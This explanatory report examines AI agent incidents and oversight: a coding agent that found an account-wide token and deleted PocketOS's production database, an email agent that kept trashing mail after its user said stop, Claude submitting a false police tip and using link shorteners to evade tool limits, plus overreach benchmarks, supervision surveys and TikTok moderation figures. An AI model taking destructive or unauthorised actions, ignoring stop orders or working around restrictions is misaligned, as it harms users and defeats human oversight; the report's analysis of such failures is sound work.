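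The newest remaining copy of the data that PocketOS could find was three months old. The company restored it and resumed service with a large gap in its records. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The data was later recovered. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". Crane wrote his article, which describes three months of reservations as gone, before this.

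The two companies agree about the request, the token and the lack of any delay, but disagree about what Railway offered its customers. Crane writes that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. He concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

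Both descriptions can be largely true. Railway's narrower tokens limit which systems a program can reach, but Crane wanted to limit what it could do in those systems. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for third-party applications that act on a user's behalf. Even a token limited to the live project might have let the program delete that project's data.

Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the request also deleted the backup entries, which made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site for disaster recovery. He does not say which copy Railway restored.

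Why the agent chose deletion is much less certain. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A language model asked to explain its actions will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate, so the reply may not be the confession Crane calls it. It is better evidence that the agent had rules against destructive commands, since Crane recognised the rules from Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. Neither account covers Cursor's approval settings, so it is unclear whether anyone could have seen the command before it ran. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time it reported the recovery.

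### The checks around the database

Several checks could have prevented the deletion or made it harmless, but some were missing and the agent's request did not go through the others.

| Check | State on 24 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive actions | Present, but the agent broke them |
| Credentials kept out of the agent's reach | Absent: the token was in a file it could read |
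| A narrow token | Partly available: Railway offered smaller scopes, but this token covered the whole account |
| Human confirmation of a deletion | Absent from the programming interface |
| Separate backups | PocketOS had a three-month-old copy; Railway had off-site copies but for over 30 hours could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible |
| Delay before erasure | 48 hours for deletions in Railway's dashboard, none through the programming interface |

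The delay was probably the most valuable of these. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have left ample time to cancel. Railway had already built a workflow that schedules a volume to be erased later, which Abdelwahab describes in another post. After the incident, the company extended the delay to requests from other software and to backups. A delay works even if the agent misjudges its task and nobody reads a prompt. That is a large advantage, because testers approved many dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

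A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent could not answer it, because a program that can send a deletion request can generally confirm it too. Crane therefore wants confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message or email, along with access tokens limited to specific operations and backups stored separately from the original data.

Abdelwahab writes that after the change "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is true of the exact request the agent sent, but an agent with a database password can still empty the tables through ordinary queries without deleting the volume. The recovery window is also short for a small company, since a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon expires on Sunday afternoon. The delay preserves the data, but customers may still lose the service until somebody restores the volume.

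### An email agent that would not stop

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to her description, which Willison reproduced. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

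Yue's real inbox was much bigger. By her account, its size triggered compaction, which condenses a long conversation, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began moving mail to the trash. A screenshot of the conversation shows Yue asking what was happening at 6:00 pm, then telling the agent not to do it at 6:01, to stop at 6:02 and, in capitals, to stop again at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, and she could not halt them from her phone, so she ran to the computer where it was running and killed its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

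Yue's explanation is plausible but unproven. When she asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her instruction, it answered that it did and had violated it. That answer is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's configuration files, but told a questioner that she might have missed one, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

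In the PocketOS case, no human could have reacted before the deletion finished. Yue reacted within minutes but could not stop the agent remotely, because she could only send it more messages. The screenshot does not make clear whether the model received those messages between commands or only later. Either way, a stop instruction is dependable only if the harness blocks further tool calls without waiting for the model to respond.

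Her instruction to get approval before acting had the same weakness, since it existed only as a sentence in the conversation. With a read-only connection to the mailbox, the agent could only have made suggestions, no matter how much of the conversation it lost. The agent had worked well on the test inbox for weeks, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the problem never appeared.

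### Claude's actions on real websites

The third case comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, which describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

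In the best-known case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide that included a form for tips. It submitted a tip through the form saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

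Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", Anthropic said in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Even without a rule about forms, a person would probably have known that inventing a witness statement was wrong. Claude's task was to make up tasks, so it also had no real user or purpose to check its idea against.

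According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers then found the submission among the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The logs contained the evidence, but nobody had looked at it in time to withdraw the tip before an investigator might have acted on it.

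Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task. The link-shortening cases fit this definition well, but the police tip does not, because no restriction stood in the way, at least according to the published details. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

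### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

A failure rate can't be calculated from published reports, because they give neither the total number of incidents nor the number of tasks in which one could have occurred. People report the incidents they notice and are willing to discuss, and journalists repeat the dramatic ones. Crane and Yue posted about their losses in public, but another company might have restored its backup and told no one. The police would have had no reason to connect a piece of spam with an AI model if Anthropic had not searched its logs.

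Even a developer with complete logs can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other case as severe. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is not a useful estimate of the risk, because this kind of incident could not have happened in most of the transcripts that the filter did not flag.

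Incident databases also repeat mistakes from early reports. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is a machine-written summary dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery. It lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The loss turned out to be temporary, and the 30 hours may be the time that had passed when Crane wrote his article. By then, his customers were already working from the old backup. Anyone who counted severe incidents from such summaries would misclassify this one.

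### An experiment on exceeding authority

Researchers can measure how often agents overstep if they set the tasks themselves. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within what a user has asked for. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, expanded 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, shopping, finance and healthcare.

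Each task has an instruction, criteria for success and a list of actions the user has not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum, from the user's account, and then reports the correct fix, so it completes the task but exceeds its authority. A run counts as a violation if the agent takes any listed action, even if no harm results.

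The researchers deliberately left out access controls so that the agent could always take the forbidden action, but they made sure it could also finish the job without doing so. Every task includes some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction or an approved method that is slower than a shortcut. One type closely resembles the case of Yue's inbox, where the agent has so much material that it loses track of an earlier limit. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure is malicious, such as a forged approval or a planted command.

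Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai, attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs.

| Runs compared | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Best combination of model, effort and harness | 10.5% |
| Worst combination | 26.6% |
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
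| Direct harm / no direct harm (91 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious pressure / ordinary pressure (87 matched pairs) | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Asked the user before finishing / did not ask | 14.0% / 21.6% |

Ordinary pressure caused more violations than attacks did, probably because developers train models to resist planted commands, while a vague request or a tempting shortcut looks like part of the job. Agents overstepped about as often when the result was harmful as when it was harmless, and the small difference could be chance. More reasoning didn't reduce violations overall. Three of the four models finished about 95% of the tasks, so the violations had little to do with inability. The harness affected the violation rate for some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

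Every task in Zhang and colleagues' experiment came from a situation known to lead agents to exceed their authorisation, so the results don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. If one everyday task in 50 involved a comparable situation, and agents overstepped in a fifth of those tasks and none of the others, the rate across all tasks would be about 0.4%. Nobody has measured how common such situations are, so the true rate in everyday use could be well above or below this.

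The 19.2% may be too low in other respects. The researchers counted only the actions on each task's list, so they would have missed any other overreach. They also limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns, which ruled out failures that build up over days. An AI model judged the runs, but this seems a minor problem because a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authority.

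Agents overstepped less often in runs where they asked the user first, but this is only a correlation. They asked in about a third of runs, perhaps more often when the limits were easier to recognise. The user was played by a model that was always available, had been told which actions were forbidden, and rejected any that the agent proposed. A real user might be unavailable or approve out of habit. Even with the simulated user, agents overstepped in 14% of the runs in which they had asked something.

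Such figures depend strongly on the design of the test. *SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 runs by coding agents, but its software steered testing towards the scenarios that triggered the most overreach, so the similarity to 19.2% is a coincidence. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) changed only the wording of the requests. Claude Code never went out of bounds when each request stated what the user consented to, but it did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement.

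A general rule is much less effective. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange care for patients, a guide explains when the agent must get consent. Agents violated permissions in 29% of runs where they had read the guide and 39% of runs where they had not. Some scheduled care without the patient's permission. Agents chose whether to open the guide, so the 10-point difference may have another cause.

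Limits written for a specific task therefore seem to work better than standing rules. Yang and colleagues found the same with coding agents, which proposed no forbidden actions once each request stated what they could touch. PocketOS had relied on standing rules, none of which mentioned that token or volume.

### Are these ordinary access-control failures?

Some engineers blame the surrounding tools, rather than the agent, when an agent wipes a production database. Will Madden, writing for the database company Prisma, calls such cases "tool failures" in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) and thinks people should be able to delegate database work safely. This diagnosis suits Prisma, which sells database tools, but it fits much of the PocketOS incident. Security engineers have long advised giving every program the least access it needs. A careless employee or a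 faulty script could have done the same damage with the same token, and Railway's interface would have handled their requests exactly as it handled the agent's.

The search for the token is harder to explain as an old problem. A conventional deployment script uses the credential its author specified, and if that fails, it reports an error and stops. When the PocketOS agent met an error, it chose a remedy nobody had suggested and searched for a credential that would allow it. It could therefore do anything that the passwords and tokens in the files it could read would allow, which was much more than PocketOS intended. Anthropic's cases of persistence follow the same pattern. In one, an agent used a link-shortening service to get around a limit on its page-fetching tool.

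This makes access control more important and more work, because before starting an agent, a company has to find stray credentials as well as restrict the ones it hands over. Railway now steers customers towards connections that use short-lived tokens, reach only chosen projects and offer a fixed set of tools. An agent can still do harm by using a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's claim that these connections make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

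Madden's argument applies less well to the other two incidents. Yue's agent would eventually have needed permission to archive and delete, and its mistake was to act before she agreed. Restricting access could have solved this only if the agent had started with permission to read and Yue had controlled when it gained permission to delete. The police form was open to anyone, so there was no token to restrict. Anthropic could have blocked all form submissions in its test browser or used offline copies of websites, but either would have made the test less realistic.

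Delayed deletion is similarly limited, because it only protects data that a service can keep for a while after a request to erase it. Email services usually keep trashed messages for a time, so Yue may have been able to restore hers. Delayed deletion doesn't help with a message to the police, who can read and act on it as soon as it arrives. A service can hold outgoing messages in a queue, but this only helps if someone checks the queue before they are sent.

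## How business agents in use are supervised

Incident reports show how oversight can fail, but not how much oversight agents normally have. Researchers have tried to measure the normal level across many deployments in three studies. Anthropic analysed tool calls made by its customers' agents, a team of academic and industry researchers questioned people who build agents, and another group documented the controls in publicly available products. All three studies describe agents in 2025 or the first weeks of 2026.

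### Nearly a million tool calls

Companies can build their own agents on Claude through Anthropic's public API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. For the study that also covered Claude Code users, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the API. Anthropic then had Claude read each call, along with the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and judge what supervision the agent had.

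By Claude's judgement, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8% of actions.

The 73% includes many kinds of human involvement, not just approval beforehand. It is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, it may count the people whose messages an agent moderates, though they have no control over the agent. At least 27% of calls therefore had no visible human involvement. People may still have checked some of those calls later, because customers can review an agent's work in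 their own systems, where Anthropic can't see it.

Anthropic also could not link separate requests into sessions, which makes the 0.8% hard to interpret. If the average task took 125 calls and ended with an email to a customer, only one call in 125 (0.8%) would be irreversible, but every task would include one.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. The figures suggest that people are more often absent from the tasks with the most steps that could go wrong. However, they compare different tasks from different customers, so they don't show that any one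 company supervises less as its work gets harder.

Claude also rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings for groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The riskiest group listed involved hidden code for stealing access keys, and it scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many such calls came from security tests, and it can't tell whether the trades involved real money. It treats the scores as rough comparisons.

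The study covers one provider, and software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls. No other field made up more than a few percent. Supervision outside software could therefore be much lower than the overall average of 73%. If people were involved in 85% of the software calls, for instance, they would have been involved in only about 61% of the rest.

### What the builders of agents reported

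Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between July and October 2025, they advertised the survey at a summit and an online course on agents at the University of California, Berkeley, at an industry meetup, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. They received 306 valid responses and based their main results on the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot with real users. They also interviewed 20 teams, starting with large technology companies in their own professional networks and then adding start-ups, other industries and other countries.

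In a survey, Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent could take before it needed input from its user. Sixty respondents with deployed systems answered. In 47% of these systems the limit was four steps or fewer, and in 68% it was ten or fewer. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 60 would give the second figure a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. People who attend events about agents may build them differently from other developers, and some companies don't let their staff discuss their systems. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

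A limit on steps is different from a requirement for approval. An agent that searches three documents, answers a question and waits for the next one needs input after four steps, but nobody has approved any of them. A ten-step limit doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file at step three. The survey's definition of "user" also included other software, although only 8% of the deployed systems mainly served software.

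In 16 of the 20 cases described in the interviews, developers kept control by fixing the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent handled insurance approvals by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment was medically necessary and then identifying risks. It decided how to carry out each step, but it could not add a new goal or change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent moved old code to a new software version in an isolated environment, where automated tests checked its changes.

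Many teams also restricted what the agent could do. Six gave it read-only access. In one of these, the agent diagnosed faults in a live service and proposed repairs, which engineers then carried out. Three teams used isolated or simulated environments. Another team gave the agent the same permissions as its user, but found that it could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

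Some teams combined escalation with later review, focusing human attention on doubtful cases. A second model scored the agent's answers, experts reviewed those with low scores, and the teams checked a random sample of the rest.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed systems relied on human evaluation. That figure comes from 31 answers to a question about which methods gave developers confidence in the quality of the output. Human evaluation included expert review, checking citations by hand, and having people attack the system to find weaknesses. The figure is therefore little evidence of whether a person examines the agent's work before it takes effect.

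Pan and colleagues found that agents could take more steps without human input when the survey results included prototypes and research systems. They conclude that teams deliberately restrict agents before release, mainly because reliability is still a problem. The interviews support this explanation, but the survey alone could not establish it because it compared different systems at one time without following any of them from prototype to release.

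### What products allow

Many companies buy a finished product instead of building an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 such products as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, a product had to be publicly available, handle general tasks, be usable without software engineering and be able to change things outside the conversation. It also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a prominent or highly valued developer. The researchers relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. They asked every developer for corrections but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

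They rated autonomy by the role left to the user, on the five-level scale from operator to observer.

| Type of product | Products | How the agent typically works | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | Carries out a set of actions, then waits for the next message | Operator to consultant |
| Browser | 5 | Continues through a whole task on websites | Approver or observer |
| Enterprise, during design | 13 | A person chooses the triggers, actions and limits | Operator or collaborator |
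| Enterprise, after deployment | The same 13 | An event can start the agent with nobody present | Consultant to observer |

The types overlap in practice. One chat product may answer a simple question, then spend a long time researching the next request on its own. ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites from a chat window, asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's browser, Comet, generally keeps working once it has a request, and users can't easily redirect it until it finishes.

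The gap in human oversight between design and use is widest in enterprise products. Suppose an employee builds an agent to process suppliers' invoices. She uses a visual canvas to choose where it reads invoices, which records it may change and when it must ask for help. She tries it on a dozen examples, checks every result and corrects the instructions. Then she sets it to start whenever an invoice arrives by email. That night an invoice arrives with a new bank account number, a case her examples didn't include, and the agent updates the supplier's record while she is asleep.

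Companies buy such products largely because events can trigger the agents, since an agent that waits for an employee to start it and approve each step saves less work. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, had documentation describing deployed agents that are triggered by events and run without human involvement. HubSpot, which sells customer relationship software, requires approval by default for actions taken by new Breeze agents. Customers can change this setting so that agents that start automatically work in the background without approval.

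Other products offer options between requiring approval for every action and requiring none. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a user to confirm an action or hand it back so that a person can change the details before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a reviewer. Under either approach, the designer has to decide in advance which actions a person should check.

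People may be worse at writing permission rules in advance than at judging actions as they come up. In an early sample of 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), those who wrote rules stopped 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions individually. Only 16 participants wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 40 points. Participants who approved actions individually still let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%.

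Someone needs to be able to stop an unattended agent that goes wrong. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop function for 20 of the 30 products. They found none for four that can run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw a deployment. For many of these platforms, public documents don't show whether the customer can monitor individual runs. Some of the missing controls may exist but be undocumented.

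### Calls, deployments and products

The 73% is a share of calls (those with human involvement), and the 68% is a share of systems (those with a limit of ten steps). They measure different things, so either could be high while the other is low.

Suppose a hypothetical company has ten agents that make a total of 1,000 tool calls a day. A coding agent makes 730 of the calls, and the other nine agents make 30 each, updating customer records or sorting invoices. The table shows what happens if the company supervises only the coding agent, or only the other nine.

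| Who has supervision | Calls supervised | Deployments supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Only the coding agent | 730 of 1,000 (73%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Only the nine small agents | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

If the company built all nine small agents on one enterprise platform, a product index would list that platform once. Its entry would be the same in both rows because the platform allows attended and unattended use. The index also gives a product with ten customers the same weight as one with ten million.

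Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overweights deployments that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly, so its 73% figure is compatible with many small agents that nobody watches. Pan and colleagues count each of those agents as one system, but their survey would include them only if the developers chose to respond. The Index leaves out agents made for a single field and those that companies build for their own use. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had built their agents without an outside framework, so most of the teams' agents would probably not appear in an index of ready-made products.

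The studies also use different tests for human involvement. An agent might make eight calls, emailing a customer at the third, and report to the person who gave it the task only after the eighth, so that nobody has a chance to stop the email. This agent would still fall within the ten-step limit in Pan and colleagues' survey, and Claude might well judge that a person was involved in all eight calls. The Index could describe the product as one that waits for its user after each turn.

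Calls are the most useful unit for estimating how often an unsupervised action could do harm, provided the count separates risky calls from harmless ones. A regulator who wants to know how many organisations need better controls should count deployments. A count of products shows buyers which controls they can get, but they still have to check whether their own staff have turned them on.

### Counts from later in 2026

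*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, 90% of which were for software development. The data don't show whether an agent ever called a downloaded tool or whether a person approved the agent's actions.

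Surveys give conflicting impressions of how much freedom companies allow agents. In June, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reported on a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers. Use of agents had risen sharply in a year, but most organisations still limited their autonomy. In July, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) found that all the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms it surveyed let agents look up information but not take actions.

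Over half of the 3,600 decision-makers in one survey said in November that their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). In December, EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* described a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics. In that survey, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

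These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys count organisations rather than agents. A bank with 200 agents belongs to the 41% if one of them can approve a loan, even if the other 199 only look things up. An organisation that monitors its ten riskiest agents but not 50 harmless ones would not be among the 6%. The surveys also cover different industries and depend on what managers know about their own systems. EY also reports that 99% of organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required intervention or repair. That category could include anything from a wrongly formatted report to a deleted database.

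*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey that asked organisations using autonomous agents the same question twice. In July, 75% said they already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow this within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The fall doesn't show that more changes now get human review, because the question combines current practice with plans, and companies can drop a plan in a month more easily than they can rebuild a working system. The two groups of respondents may also have differed.

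These later counts show that agents have more tools for acting and that many managers report giving agents authority. None of the counts repeats Anthropic's measurement of calls or Pan and colleagues' question about steps, so they don't show whether the share of actions with a person involved has fallen since early 2026.

The Singapore Consensus interprets Anthropic's research as evidence that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears". This interpretation is based mainly on findings about experienced Claude Code users, who approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more often. For business agents on the public API, Anthropic found less human involvement in complex tasks and could not tell whether people were monitoring the agents in some other way.

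Anthropic nevertheless advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action, because it thinks this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It would prefer that governments ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. The API figures don't test this advice because they don't measure harm.

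## Automatic removal of posts, videos and accounts on social platforms

A company that runs a few business agents can have an employee approve each important action, but a large social platform removes too much content for that. TikTok took down about 188.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, roughly 24 a second, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). TikTok's staff write the rules, judge doubtful cases and decide appeals, but software handles most removals on its own. The main human check comes after the removal, usually only if the user asks for it.

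### From upload to appeal

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, explains how the company checks videos. Suppose a user uploads a video of a chef sharpening knives. Before the video appears, software compares it with material that TikTok already knows is banned. To detect images of child sexual abuse, the software uses hashes, which are digital fingerprints that child protection organisations compile and share. Other software looks for edited copies of banned videos and sound clips. The knife video is new, so it matches none of this material.

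Classifiers then examine the images, sound, title and description. One of them detects a weapon and gives the video a score that estimates how likely it is to break a rule. If the score is very high, the system removes the video automatically. TikTok limits automatic removal to the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity. If the score is middling, a moderator decides whether TikTok will post the video. TikTok posts videos with low scores, but moderators may still see them later if users report them or they attract a lot of views.

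In 2024, over 96% of the content that TikTok's software removed came down before anyone had viewed it. This protects viewers, but it also means that only the uploader is likely to notice a mistaken removal.

When TikTok removes content, it notifies the person who posted it, gives a reason and offers an appeal. In the EU it must also send a statement of reasons to a public database. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) shows one such statement from May 2026. It lists the removal under harassment and bullying and summarises TikTok's rule, but the only fact it gives about the case is that someone had reported a violation. The database leaves out the removed content, so outsiders can't judge whether the removal was right.

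If the user appeals, a moderator decides whether to reinstate the video. TikTok also bans accounts for severe or repeated violations, and it removes accounts that seem to belong to children under 13. It removed more than 26 million of these suspected under-13 accounts in the second quarter of 2026. Users can appeal both bans and removals.

### Choosing the threshold

The platform has to choose the score at which its system removes a video and the score at which it sends one to a moderator. Suppose users upload a million videos, of which 10,000 break the rules, and a classifier scores each one.

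| Score | Violating videos | Harmless videos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or above | 6,000 | 60 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 1,200 | 5,440 |
| Below 0.50 | 800 | 984,000 |

The next table compares three policies, assuming that moderators never make a mistake.

| Policy | Harmless videos removed | Videos for moderators | Violations left up | Automated share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
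| Remove from 0.95, review from 0.50 | 60 | 9,140 | 800 | 65% |
| Remove from 0.80, review from 0.50 | 560 | 6,640 | 800 | 88% |
| Remove from 0.80, no review | 560 | 0 | 2,000 | 100% |

Lowering the removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 means moderators review 2,500 fewer videos, but the system wrongly removes 500 more. Ending human review eliminates the remaining review work but leaves another 1,200 violations online. The automated share of removals rises from 65% to 100%, even though the classifier has not improved. A platform can set a different threshold for each rule, and it makes sense to accept more wrongful removals where a missed violation would do serious harm.

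Engineers describe these results by precision, the share of removed items that broke the rules, and recall, the share of violations that the system removes. Lowering the threshold in the example cuts precision from 99% to 93% and raises recall from 60% to 80%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is much less useful because violations are rare. A system that removed nothing in the example would be 99% accurate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported to the EU for the second half of 2025. Facebook's accuracy rounded to 100% and its precision was 96%, but its recall was only 52%, so by its own figures its automated systems missed almost half of the violations.

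### TikTok's automated share

TikTok publishes worldwide removal figures every quarter. In the table, the figures for the second quarter of 2025 come from The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, those in the next two rows from IT-Online, and those in the last row from allAfrica.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Credited to automation | Other removals | Reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
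| Q2 2025 | 189 million | 164 million (87%) | 25 million | 7.4 million (3.9%) |
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million (87.0%) | 22.7 million | 8.4 million (4.8%) |
| Q1 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million (96.7%) | 6.0 million | 8.8 million (4.8%) |
| Q2 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.3 million (97.4%) | 5.0 million | 6.3 million (3.3%) |

The removals in the last row were about 0.4% of the 42.2 billion videos that users published that quarter.

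The automated share of TikTok's removals barely changed between the two 2025 quarters, then rose by almost ten percentage points in early 2026. Removals not credited to automation fell by nearly three-quarters, from 22.7 million to 6.0 million. TikTok may have lowered its thresholds for automatic removal or given moderators' work to language models, which it had recently started to use. It may also have changed what it counts.

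Neither IT-Online nor allAfrica mentions a new definition in reporting the 2026 figures, but TikTok's wording changed. For the first quarter, it credited "automated detection technologies". For the second, it credited automated enforcement, which it described as "trend models and AI moderation". If TikTok used to count a language model's decisions with those of moderators, counting them as automated instead would raise the automated share without changing how it handled any video.

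The figures may also cover different countries. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* that a separate American company took over TikTok in the United States on 22 January 2026 and now publishes its own enforcement data. If the global totals no longer include the United States, the mix of videos has changed. This could explain the whole jump only if American videos had made up most of the 22.7 million other removals, which is unlikely.

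allAfrica's report also uses the 97.4% in two ways. In one passage automated systems "detected" that share of violations, and in another they "detected and removed" the videos. A classifier can flag a video that a moderator then examines and removes, so a system that detects 97.4% of violations may decide far fewer cases alone.

TikTok reported to the EU that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review from July to December 2025, according to Social Media Today. The worldwide figure for late 2025 was lower, at 87%, but it covers different material. The EU total of about 112 million removals includes live streams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. The previous EU report, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), gave a total of 27.8 million. Adding comments probably accounts for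 much of the fourfold increase and may also have raised the automated share.

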